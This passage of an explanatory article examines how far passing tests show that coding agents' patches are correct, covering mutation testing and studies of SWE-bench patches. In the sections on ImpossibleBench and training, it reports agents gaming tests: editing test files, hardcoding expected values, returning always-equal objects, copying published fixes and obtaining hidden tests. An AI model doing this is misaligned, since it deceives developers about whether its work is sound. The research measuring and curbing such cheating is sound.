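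Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which means earning a high score by exploiting the measure of success. This label seems too broad. Making features work together is harder than making each work alone, so an honest but incomplete effort would also produce a gap. Either way, the code has real faults that the visible tests missed.

### Tests that no honest patch can pass

To isolate deliberate exploitation, a researcher needs a task that an honest agent must fail. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates such tasks by changing the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the written specification. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value. For the web shop, this would be a test requiring four pages for 25 items. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds a copy with a different expected value, so no consistent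 function can pass both. An agent can still pass by adding a line such as `if items == 25: return 4`, or by editing the test file.

A language model altered the tests. Zhong and colleagues then ran each altered test suite on the developers' patch and on the unmodified code, and dropped the task if either passed. This left 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in each version. The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass counted as cheating.

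GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. On one-off versions of self-contained programming puzzles, where it had no tools, it passed only 2.9 percent. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's used a wider range of tricks, such as returning an object that compares as equal to any text, or counting the calls to a function and giving a different answer the second time.

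These figures measure how often an agent cheats when it cannot succeed honestly, so they are not estimates of how many ordinary patches are fraudulent. Some of the passes may also come from misreading what was wanted, though that excuse is harder to accept for an object that compares equal to everything. In one pass, Claude Opus 4.1 kept an outdated setting because the altered test expected it, and explained that this preserved backward compatibility. A human programmer might have made the same choice, since developers often treat a test as the most precise statement of what they want.

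Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 percent on the conflicting puzzles, but only from 66 to 54 percent on the conflicting repository tasks. Letting the agent hand the task to a human lowered the repository rate further, from 54 to 9 percent, though the same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but somewhat lowered performance on the original benchmark.

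Later models still cheat on impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5 percent of a set of such problems, compared with 45.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Telling the models not to cheat lowered the rates to 20.0 and 37.5 percent, respectively. These rates cannot be compared directly with GPT-5's because Anthropic used a different set of problems.

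### When passing tests is the training goal

Developers also use tests to train coding models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward is for passing the test suite, training reinforces a wrong patch that passes as much as a correct one. Selecting for passing tests then changes the model itself, which also affects the code it writes for tasks it has not seen.

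In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) describes this problem in training its own models. An automated review of one model's training attempts found signs of fitting the visible tests in 30 percent of them. These attempts passed 52 percent of the time, compared with an average of 60 percent, so about 15 percent of all attempts showed the behaviour and still received a reward. Because the label describes how the agent worked, some of those patches may well have been correct.

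Looking up a published solution was the behaviour most strongly associated with success, and 72 percent of the attempts that did so passed. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also reports a tendency toward reward hacking in early experiments with another model, and describes agents that downloaded the project's own fix. Copying a published fix inflates the score but does not necessarily leave a defect, since the copied code may be good.

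In the Qwen Team's main result, the share of tasks its model solved by illegitimate means fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent across three versions of SWE-bench after the team added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor for suspicious behaviour. The share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. This is good evidence that developers can suppress shortcuts they know how to recognize, but the figures don't measure how many patches were wrong before or after the change.

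### Stronger tests and better models

This problem may be temporary, because stronger hidden tests lower *f* and better models raise *p*, and either change makes a passing patch more likely to be correct. Cutting *f* from 0.2 to 0.02 raises that chance from 0.77 to 0.97 on the easier task, and from 0.09 to about 0.5 on the harder one. For a model that is right 90 percent of the time, the chance would be 0.98 even with the weaker tests.

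The evidence supports much of this. Smith and colleagues found that patches overfitted less when the repair tools had fuller test suites. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, a larger share of the passing answers were correct when the model was stronger. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, though even the best model had a gap. ImpossibleBench supports hiding the tests, at least as a defence against deliberate exploitation.

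However, better tests won't produce a correct patch if the agent can't write one. When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with tests that exposed its wrong patches, it produced no patches. That is better than a wrong patch, but it leaves the bug unfixed.

Stricter tests can also reject more correct patches. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) checked agent-written tests against known correct and incorrect patches for 619 tasks. The configuration that caught the most incorrect patches rejected 88.57 percent of them but accepted only 50.20 percent of the correct ones. This makes *f*/*c* about 0.23, slightly worse than for tests that accept a fifth of incorrect patches and every correct one. Agents can also gain access to hidden tests. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, describes one agent that obtained the hidden test files and copied the expected error message into its patch.

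A better model raises *p* on a given task, but if people respond by assigning harder tasks, *p* on the tasks they assign may stay the same. It is also unclear whether a better model's remaining mistakes are easier or harder to catch. On ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, but the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

Both parts of the reply apply to undetected faults that already violate a current requirement. A patch with a change-dependent fault meets every current requirement, so it passes any fair test of those requirements, hidden or not. Adding more such tests therefore leaves *f* at 1 for these faults, and *f* falls only when someone also tests the code under a changed input, environment or neighbouring piece of code.

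## Mutation testing: would the tests notice a fault?

How far to trust a passing patch depends on *f*, the chance that a wrong patch passes the tests. Most projects have no collection of wrong patches for measuring *f*, but they can generate some through mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant is killed if any test fails on it and survives if it passes them all.

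### Five mutants of one function

Suppose the web shop now has the correct rounding formula, and the owner has decided never to show more than 50 pages:

```python
def page_count(items, per_page):
    pages = (items + per_page - 1) // per_page
    if pages > 50:
        return 50
    return pages
```

The project keeps its tests for 25 items, 7 items and a page size of zero, and adds one that expects 50 pages for 900 items at 10 to a page. All four pass, and together they run every line. Mutation testing then works like this:

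1. Choose the mutation operators, which are rules for altering code, such as swapping one comparison for another or deleting a statement.
2. Apply one operator in one place to create each mutant. Discard any that do not compile or that duplicate another.
3. Run the tests on each mutant and count the kills.
4. Set aside equivalent mutants, whose text differs from the original but whose behaviour never does.
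5. Compute the mutation score: killed / (total − equivalent).

| Mutant | Alteration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | `items + per_page` becomes `items - per_page` | Killed: 25 items give 1 page |
| B | `- 1` disappears | Survives |
| C | `>` becomes `<` | Killed: 25 items give 50 pages |
| D | The whole `if` block disappears | Killed: 900 items give 90 pages |
| E | `>` becomes `>=` | Equivalent |

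The score is 3 / (5 − 1), or 75 percent. The surviving mutant, B, gives the same answers below the 50-page limit as the agent's faulty patch for the original bug report, `items // per_page + 1`. A fifth test, which checks that 20 items produce 2 pages, kills B and raises the score to 100 percent.

No test can kill E. It runs differently from the original only when `pages` is exactly 50, and then both versions return 50. The equivalence is easy to see here, but no program can decide for every mutant whether it is equivalent to the original, so people have to inspect the surviving mutants or accept an error in the score. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats the share of equivalent mutants as negligible and leaves them in the total. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 5 to 20 percent. If 20 percent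 of the mutants were equivalent, a test suite that killed all the others would score only 80 percent.

### What it takes to kill a mutant

To detect a mutation, a test has to run the altered code, and the alteration has to put a wrong value into the program's state. That value must then reach an output, and the test must check that output closely enough to fail.

With 25 items, mutant B computes 35 where the original computes 34. The state is wrong, but dividing by 10 and dropping the remainder gives 3 either way, so the error never reaches the output. With 20 items, mutant B computes 30 and the original computes 29, so the results are 3 and 2. A test that checked only that the page count was positive would still pass.

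Code coverage, the share of lines or branches that the tests run, measures only whether a test reaches the code. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Google of a function that creates a buffer, copies content into it and returns it. The tests run every line but never check the buffer's contents, so they still pass after a mutation deletes the line that copies the content.

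Tests written by language models often run code without detecting faults in it. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) reports line coverage close to 100 percent but widely varying mutation scores. The correlation between the two was only 0.11. Suites with more tests tended to have somewhat lower mutation scores (correlation −0.31), possibly because models write more tests for complicated classes.

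### Why small faults might stand in for real ones

Few real bugs consist of a single wrong operator, so mutation testing relies on two assumptions to connect its artificial faults with real ones. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues describe the first, the competent programmer assumption, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. It holds that a capable programmer who understood the task will have written a program that is "close" to a correct one, even if it is wrong. The second is the coupling effect, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) observed in *Hints on Test Data Selection*: tests that uncover simple errors in many cases also uncover much more complex ones.

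Coding agents don't always fit the first assumption. The `+ 1` patch is one small edit away from a correct program, but the lookup table that an agent in SpecBench submitted as a compiler is far from one. Mutants seem a better model of an agent's slips than of its shortcuts or misunderstandings.

### Do mutation scores track real faults?

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) used both developer-written and automatically generated tests to examine whether detecting mutants correlates with detecting real faults. It found a statistically significant correlation that did not depend on code coverage.

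Papadakis and colleagues reached a less favourable result in 2018. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) summarizes their work as finding, over a large set of faults, only a weak correlation between mutation score and real fault detection once they controlled for the size of the test suite. A suite of 200 tests will usually kill more mutants and find more real bugs than a suite of 20, so the two measures could rise together even if the mutation score added no information beyond the number of tests.

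The two findings are compatible, since holding coverage constant does not hold size constant. They also apply to different decisions. The 2018 result is a concern for someone choosing between two suites of equal size. Adding a test for a surviving mutant makes the suite larger anyway, so a developer deciding whether to write one wants to know whether that test is likely to catch a real bug.

In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026), Zhao, Zhou and Cohen repeated the analysis with about 101,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods with known bugs. Each model wrote one suite from the buggy version of a method and one from the fixed version, but the comparison with mutation scores used only the suites written from fixed code. A test counted as finding the bug if it passed on the fixed version and failed on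 the buggy one. Across 13 model configurations, the average mutation score correlated strongly with the share of bugs found (0.86), and the correlation remained fairly strong when every suite had the same number of tests (0.70 to 0.83).

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen attribute the difference from the earlier work to how the test suites were built. Papadakis and colleagues drew a set number of tests from a project-wide pool, so a larger sample almost automatically exercised more behaviour. A language model instead writes as many tests as each method seems to need.

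This is weaker support for mutation testing than it looks. The correlation comes from 13 data points, and it nearly vanished among suites from a single model. Average branch coverage, which takes much less computation to measure, predicted bug detection equally well (also 0.86). For ranking models as test writers, mutation scores may add little until all the models reach such high coverage that it no longer distinguishes them.

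In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), Google engineers tested whether mutation testing would have alerted developers to a bug before it entered the code. They took 1,502 high-priority bugs and generated mutants in the lines that each fix later changed. For 1,043 bugs, or 70 percent, at least one mutant passed the tests that existed before the fix but failed the tests developers added with it. The old tests already covered the faulty code, so a coverage report would not have revealed the gap.

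The 70 percent is closer to an upper limit than a forecast of how many bugs the method would prevent. A developer shown the surviving mutant would still have had to take it seriously and write a test with the right expected value. The researchers also generated every mutant they could for this study, whereas Google's everyday system shows developers only a few.

They examined 50 of the bugs that had no such mutant and found that stronger or additional operators could have helped with 27. For the other 23, no obvious operator exists, because the mistake was in something such as a configuration setting or a high-level specification. Mutation testing can show whether the tests check how an algorithm is implemented, but not whether the programmer chose the right algorithm.

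### A high score on wrong code

A mutation score measures how well the tests around an agent's change detect faults, not whether the change is correct. If the shop had accepted the faulty `+ 1` patch and an agent had then written tests by recording the code's output, one test would expect 3 pages for 20 items. The suite could kill every mutant and score 100 percent even though the code was wrong whenever the number of items was an exact multiple of the page size.

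Zhao, Zhou and Cohen found a real case in a Java function that compares two pieces of text. The buggy version returned false when the same letters were stored in two different types of text object. A model given this version wrote a test that expected false, but the same model expected true when given the fixed version.

The procedure also starts from tests that pass on the unaltered program, so an evaluator has to remove any test that exposes an existing bug. For this reason they consider mutation scores inapplicable when the code under test may already be faulty, which is normal when someone is judging a new patch.

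If a mutant survives, a later edit could introduce the same fault without any test failing. If the shop's correct function has no test for 20 items, a programmer tidying the formula next year could drop the `- 1` and see every test pass. The function has no latent defect now, and the later edit would be to blame for the fault, but the function's owners have less protection than their passing tests suggest.

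A surviving mutant can still lead a programmer to an existing fault that the tests miss. To kill mutant B, the programmer has to write a test with the right answer for 20 items, and if the current code returns 3, that test fails. Change-dependent faults are harder to find this way. Mutation operators alter existing code, so they would not have revealed that the agent left the definitions of `xrange` and `_number_types` out of `parse_crontab`.

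### Google shows developers a few mutants at a time

Running every test on every mutant takes a lot of computation. Google has about two billion lines of code and runs more than 500 million tests a day, so its engineers do not compute a mutation score. Petrović and colleagues describe a service that starts when a developer submits a change for review. It mutates only changed lines that at least one test runs, makes at most one mutant per line, and shows some surviving mutants as review comments. Its five mutation operators replace arithmetic, logical or comparison operators, insert operators such as "not", and delete statements.

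The same restriction would suit agent evaluation, because the amount of computation then depends on the size of the patch rather than the project. A patch that changes 20 lines yields at most 20 mutants.

Irrelevant mutants were as much of a problem as computing time. At first, developers judged 85 percent of mutants unproductive, meaning that the mutant was equivalent or that killing it would take a test not worth having. One such mutation changes the initial capacity of a Java list from 64 to 16. A test could check the capacity, but it would fail whenever somebody tuned the setting, even though the program still worked. The engineers wrote more than a hundred rules to exclude such code, including logging statements, and the share of productive mutants rose from 15 to 89 percent.

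The Google team tracked files over six years and found that developers wrote more tests for files in which the service had often reported mutants, and that fewer new mutants survived there. The projects had chosen to use the service, so the comparison was not randomized.

### Meta's hardening and catching tests

Engineers at Meta use mutants to generate tests as well as to judge them. In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025) distinguish two purposes for generated tests. A hardening test, which protects against future regressions, passes on the current version of the code but would rightly fail on some possible next version. A catching test fails on the current version and, if the failure is justified, has found a fault in the change under review.

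Most test generators keep only tests that pass, which assumes the current behaviour is correct. Harman and colleagues call this the "Regression Only Trap", because such tests cannot reveal bugs already in the code they were generated from. They also show that a hardening test can catch a later fault but miss an existing one. In their example, a new product should start with an empty list of suppliers, and a test asserts `not locs`. In Python, that expression is true for both an empty list and `None`. The test would catch an edit that put a supplier in the list, but it passes if an existing bug leaves the list missing.

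Meta's hardening tool, ACH, uses a language model to write a mutant and then a test that kills it. ACH proposes the test to an engineer only if it passes on the real code, fails on the mutant and catches something that no existing test does. A mutant killed by a test cannot be equivalent to the original code, so nobody has to check for equivalence by inspection. The engineer confirms that the behaviour the test expects is correct.

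For catching tests, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that runs on risky changes before they enter the code base:

1. A language model infers the purpose of the change from the code, its title and its summary, and lists mistakes a programmer might make in carrying it out.
2. It turns each mistake into a mutant of the old version.
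3. It writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the mutant.
4. The system runs those tests on the new version. Each failure is a candidate catch.

In the web shop example, the model might predict that a fix for the missing last page could add an extra page. A test expecting 2 pages for 20 items would pass on the old code and fail on the agent's `+ 1` patch, correctly revealing a bug. A test expecting 2 pages for 25 items would also pass on the old code and fail on the patch, but that failure would be a false alarm because the patch was meant to change that result.

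Most of the effort goes into sorting real catches from false alarms. The system found a candidate catch for 7.9 percent of changes, compared with 1.6 percent when the team generated mutation-guided hardening tests from the old version without looking at the change. After automatic filters narrowed the candidates, the team contacted engineers about 41. Eight were real faults, and four of those would have caused serious failures in production.

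That is a true positive rate of 19.5 percent, far below the 80 percent that Harman and colleagues suggested engineers would tolerate. Becker and colleagues report that dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes, so the lower rate may be acceptable for high-risk code. The system also misses faults in entirely new features, because each test must first pass on the old version.

Becker and colleagues estimate that a hardening test fails on roughly 1 percent of the changes they run it on, and some of those failures reflect intended changes. A single test is therefore unlikely to catch a fault soon, though it is more likely to do so in code that people edit often.

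### Mutants written by language models

Fixed operators make crude faults, but language models can write more realistic ones, such as confusing rows with columns in a chart. Wang and colleagues' tool, SMART, searches 130,000 real bugs and their fixes for examples that resemble the code being tested, and gives them to a model fine-tuned on realistic mutants.

Wang and colleagues evaluated SMART on 1,991 real Java bugs. One measure was whether the tests that expose a bug also kill the mutants made from the same code. The rate was 92.61 percent for SMART and 57.86 percent for an earlier tool, LLMut. This measure is easy to satisfy, since a mutant that crashes immediately will fail every test, including those that expose the bug.

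A stricter measure, the Ochiai coefficient, compares the set of tests that fail on the mutant with the set that fail on the bug. It divides the number of tests the two sets share by the square root of the product of their sizes. If one test fails on the bug, and that test and three others fail on the mutant, the coefficient is 1/√(1 × 4), or 0.5. SMART averaged 0.38 and LLMut 0.26, so even the better tool's mutants usually behaved quite differently from the real bugs.

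To find mutants that existing tests miss, Kiele and colleagues gave a model a correct solution and its tests, and asked it for a subtle bug that would pass them all. They then ran each mutant that passed against a much larger hidden test suite to check whether it was faulty. On HumanEval, 87.7 percent of attempts produced a verified fault that the visible tests missed. The rate was 12.2 percent when the model could not see the tests, and 4.4 percent for mutmut, a conventional tool with fixed operators.

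Such a model would probably find mutant B quickly, because it has access to the shop's tests and none of them uses an exact multiple. However, an evaluator should not calculate a mutation score from these mutants, because the model designed them to survive and the score would be low for almost any suite. The experiment also used short functions with few visible tests (an average of 7.7 on HumanEval), and finding a gap in the tests of a large repository is likely to be harder. *SWE-ABS* (2026) uses an adversarial approach to strengthen a coding benchmark's own tests.

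### How well agents' own tests kill mutants

When an agent writes both a feature and its tests, those tests may be the main protection against later mistakes. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a complete test suite for each of 165 command-line programs, using detailed written specifications but without seeing the programs. The researchers then ran the suites on an average of 74 mutants per program, each breaking one requirement. In a separate task, the agents wrote the programs themselves.

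| Agent's model | Mutants killed | Own tests that are valid | Reference tests its own programs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

A test is valid here if it passes on the reference program. Most of the agents' tests were valid, so someone who ran them would see a large suite pass and could easily conclude that the program was well protected.

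Each mutant in the set fails at least one reference test, so equivalent mutants do not explain the low scores. Unclear specifications do not seem to explain them either. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the reference program, its share of valid tests rose to 98.4 percent, but its tests killed only 38.1 percent of the mutants.

Egashira and colleagues found that agents often tested a main function but left out combinations of inputs. For example, a code search tool should accept several files at once, but one mutant ignored every file after the first. Sol's test supplied only one file and missed the fault. In another case, Opus chose the right input but checked the result too loosely. It asked the tool for a completion script for the Elvish command shell, then checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands. The mutant passed even though it produced a script for a different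 shell.

Opus's test suite alone killed 54 percent of the mutants, and adding Sol's and Gemini's suites raised that to 59 percent. The other 41 percent survived all three, which suggests that using a second model to check the first one's tests would leave many of the same gaps.

These scores do not estimate the share of ordinary faults that agents' tests would catch. The researchers refined the mutants until 73 percent of them failed exactly one reference test, in suites with a median of 679 tests. Real mistakes are often much easier to catch. In *SWEPatchTest*, Sol's tests caught most of the wrong patches that coding agents had written, but partly because the tests were so strict that they also rejected many correct ones. TestSuiteBench ignores invalid tests when it counts kills, so such strictness does not raise its scores.

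SWE-Mutation, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, uses 2,636 mutants across 800 tasks. It applies them to the smaller job of testing the fix for one reported issue. Results also depend on the style of test. In *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents told to write property-based tests, which check a general rule on many random inputs, found between 42.1 and 83.4 percent of the injected bugs, depending on the model.

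Detailed specifications probably raised the agents' scores in TestSuiteBench. On 30 programs with extensive official documentation, Sol killed 25.5 percent of the mutants when it worked from the researchers' specification and 4.0 percent when it worked from the documentation. Raising Sol's reasoning setting from low to its highest level increased its score on the full benchmark from 31.3 to 46.5 percent, at about five times the cost. Agents could run mutation testing on their own suites before submitting them, but seldom did so without being told. Opus tried to create mutants in 33 of the 165 tasks, and Sol in none.

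## How many accepted agent patches are wrong

A surviving mutant shows that a wrong patch could pass the tests, but not how often agents write such patches. Four studies address this by applying closer checks to agents' patches that passed SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the method, between 1 and 20 percent of these patches fail. The choice of extra tests seems to explain more of this range than the choice of agents.

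### Behaviour that differs from the developers' fix

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 accepted patches from the agents CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. They first ran every test file in each repository, not only those the original pull request edited. To exclude unstable tests, they reran any suspicious test 20 times on the reference patch, and they ignored failures that concerned only coding style. After these exclusions, 68 patches (7.8 percent) broke something the developers already tested. One patch wrote Django session data in a form that the existing read function apparently could not decode.

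To look for errors that no developer test covers, they built a tool called PatchDiff, which compares an agent's patch with the reference patch:

1. Run the developers' tests on both versions and record which functions lead to the changed code.
2. Choose up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the change.
3. Have a language model, GPT-4o mini, write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
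4. Run each of these tests 20 times on both versions. Keep it only if it passes every time on one version and fails at least once on the other.

PatchDiff found such a test for 260 patches, or 29.6 percent. But a patch can behave differently from the reference without being wrong. For example, one issue was about the plotting library Matplotlib crashing when a user saved a figure in Python's pickle format. The agent's patch removes the figure's link to its drawing canvas and leaves that link empty after loading, while the developers' version keeps the canvas accessible. The correct behavior is not specified in the issue.

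Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51 because the issues did not specify the relevant details. One author made these judgments and consulted a second when in doubt.

If the same share of all 260 patches is wrong, about 74 are wrong. Another 23 had failed the developers' tests without PatchDiff detecting a difference, which brings the total to about 97 of 877, or 11 percent. With the margin of error for a sample of 77, the range is roughly 8 to 14 percent. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the figure would be about 31 percent.

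*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly describes 29.6 percent of accepted patches as "behaviorally incorrect", nearly triple the estimate that Wang and colleagues support.

### Generated tests with a human check

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to add tests to the benchmark. The model first located the files, functions and lines where new tests belonged, then made 61 attempts at writing them. Whenever the agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results, two researchers reviewed the tests and patches and agreed on whether the original tests were inadequate.

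In one task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing data. The developers' test removed the same rows from both columns, x and y. When the new test removed a value from x alone, one agent's patch stopped with an error.

The researchers found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Of the 584 accepted patches for those tasks, 92 (15.7 percent) were wrong. This error rate applies only to this group, since each task was included because its tests had missed a wrong patch.

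Another 79 wrong patches had passed because SWE-bench misread the test logs. When a result ran over two lines, the script that extracts test names from the logs could record a comment such as "Regression for #9362" as a test name. After correcting both problems, Yu and colleagues found 169 wrong patches in total.

Human review makes UTBoost's individual rejections credible, but the method finds few errors. In a later study by a team that included two of the same researchers, UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of 11,041 more recent accepted patches, just under 1 percent.

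### Writing wrong patches to find missing tests

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, describe that later study. The 11,041 patches came from the 30 highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. For each task, their system builds a stronger test suite as follows:

1. GPT-5 receives the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and writes tests for unusual cases.
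2. It checks those tests for details that only the reference patch would satisfy, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
3. A program-slicing tool finds the lines that feed values into the changed lines or use values from them, within the same function or class.
4. GPT-5 writes more tests for any of those lines that the suite does not run.
5. It then writes up to two mutants of the reference patch, which should be wrong but pass the developers' tests.
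6. Three language-model judgments, combined by majority vote, determine whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the reference.
7. If a wrong mutant passes the new suite, GPT-5 adds a test that rejects it. If an equivalent mutant fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

For the web shop's page count, step 4 might add a test for the 50-page limit. In step 5, GPT-5 might write the version that always adds one page, and step 7 would then add a test with 20 items.

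The finished suites rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8 percent. The agent TRAE, with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. All 30 agents changed position, but their original scores spanned only 8.4 points, so fairly small corrections could reorder them.

Much of the effect came from simply writing more tests. The tests from the opening steps rejected at least one accepted patch in 190 tasks. Slicing raised the number of such tasks to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251.

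### A password that is a number

One of the gaps that Yu and colleagues describe is in a Django task, django-10973. The issue asked the developers to start PostgreSQL's command-line program with Python's `subprocess.run` and to pass the database password in an environment variable called `PGPASSWORD`. Environment variables must contain text. In simplified form, the two versions are:

```python
# Reference patch
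if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)

# Agent's patch
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The reference patch converts the password to text, but 25 accepted patches leave out the conversion. They still pass the developers' test because its password, `'secret'`, is already text. They fail the strengthened suite, which includes a test with a whole number as the password.

Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong. With these patches, a user whose settings contain the password 123456 without quotation marks cannot open a database session. Whether that is an undetected present fault depends on whether Django has to accept a numeric password. The developers' use of `str()` suggests they wanted to accept one. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, does not mention numeric passwords, and a maintainer could reasonably call one a mistake in the settings.

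### How many of the rejections are fair?

A test written with access to the reference patch may enforce the developers' incidental choices. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when it displayed binary data. The developers fixed this with a function that shortens long values, and set its limit to 42 characters. The function's default is 240, and the issue did not specify a limit. A generated test required the output to be no longer than 42 characters, so it would have rejected correct fixes that allowed longer output.

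Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found problems of this sort in 53 tasks. They revised or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6 percent, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with such problems, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

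The 53 repaired tasks still deserve some suspicion. They account for 501 rejections, or 23 percent of the total, although they make up under 11 percent of the benchmark. Leaving them out reduces the number of rejections to 1,683. The new tests reject at least one accepted patch in 45 of the 53 repaired tasks (85 percent), compared with 206 of the other 447 (46 percent). The repaired tasks may have had weaker original tests, but some unfair requirements may also remain after the repair.

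Two of the researchers also examined 100 rejected patches and sorted them by type of error. The largest groups were logic errors (47) and incomplete fixes (35). In one logic error, a Django button for saving a copy of a record should have required only permission to add records, but the agent's patch also required permission to change them. These results are limited evidence about false rejections, because the published categories have none for patches that were correct after all. In its conference slides, the team reports somewhat different shares (46 percent logic errors and 29 percent incomplete fixes) and moderate agreement between the people who labelled the patches (a kappa of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement).

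### PROBE keeps fewer tests

Li and colleagues built a similar system, PROBE, with stricter rules for keeping a test:

1. Alter the reference patch in many ways, using 32 fixed mutation operators and ten variants from GPT-5 mini.
2. Discard variants that differ only in appearance, or that a language model judges to be equivalent to the reference.
3. Run the developers' tests and keep the variants that pass. Li and colleagues call these surviving variants.
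4. Have GPT-5 mini write tests that distinguish the reference patch from a surviving variant, using only the program's public functions.
5. Keep a test only if it passes on the reference patch and fails on at least one surviving variant.
6. Rewrite the reference patch without changing its behaviour, for instance by renaming variables or replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop. Discard any test that now fails.
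7. Use a language model to discard other tests that check details of the implementation.

At least one variant survived in 385 of the 500 tasks, or 77 percent. Steps 6 and 7 removed 23 percent of the candidate tests, which left 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. When Li and colleagues applied these tests to the ten highest-scoring agents, their scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. The tests rejected 329 of about 3,850 patches, or 8.5 percent.

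The 77 percent is much larger than the 8.5 percent because it measures what the tests can miss rather than what agents wrote. GPT-5 mini could see the developers' tests and was told to write wrong code that would pass them. An agent trying to fix the issue makes such a mistake only by accident. However, the 8.5 percent may be too low, because PROBE could not have caught any wrong patches in the 174 tasks that had a surviving variant but received no new test.

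Li and colleagues also examined 77 tasks to see why variants had survived. In 43, the existing tests covered too few inputs, and in 15 they missed one of the paths the fix had changed. In another 13, the assertions were too weak. In the remaining six, the tests didn't account for the program's environment. The password task is one of these six, because its test doesn't cover the case where `PGPASSWORD` already has a value.

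### A function that nobody updated

The task django-11276 shows how PROBE's tests can catch an incomplete fix. Django's `escape()` function replaces special characters so that a browser displays them as text instead of reading them as part of the page's code. The task was to change the format of these replacements. For example, an apostrophe would become `&#x27;` instead of `&#39;`. Browsers display both as an apostrophe.

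Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses into links. It receives escaped text and must convert these codes back into ordinary characters before processing an address. The developers therefore updated both functions. An agent called Trae updated only `escape()`, so `urlize()` was still written for the old codes.

| Check | Reference patch | Trae's patch |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' test: output of `escape()` | Pass | Pass |
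| PROBE's test: final link from `urlize()` | Pass | Fail |

PROBE found the gap when it altered the `urlize()` part of the reference patch and the developers' tests still passed. GPT-5 mini then wrote a test that runs text through both functions and checks the final address. This rejection is easier to defend than the one for the numeric password, because a change to `escape()` should not break working links.

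Li and colleagues inspected 66 of the 329 rejected patches, with two people classifying them independently, and judged all 66 invalid, though elsewhere in the paper they mention one ambiguous case. Even with no mistakes in a random sample of 66, up to about 4.5 percent of the rejected patches could have been wrongly rejected, but that would hardly change the estimate.

### Why the estimates differ

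SWE-ABS and PROBE have eight agents in common, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the tests from the effect of the agents. Here are four of them, with the percentage of tasks resolved:

| Agent | Original tests | With SWE-ABS's tests | With PROBE's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 62.2 | 72.4 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 65.4 | 71.4 |
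| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 61.2 | 68.8 |
| TRAE, June 2025 version | 75.2 | 58.0 | 66.2 |

The eight agents lost an average of 14.6 points with SWE-ABS's tests and 7.2 with PROBE's. The agents are the same, so the tests must account for nearly all of the difference. PROBE's top ten also included two agents using Claude Opus 4.5 that were not in the SWE-ABS study. These two lost the least, at 4.2 points each, but excluding them raises PROBE's average drop only from 6.6 to 7.2 points.

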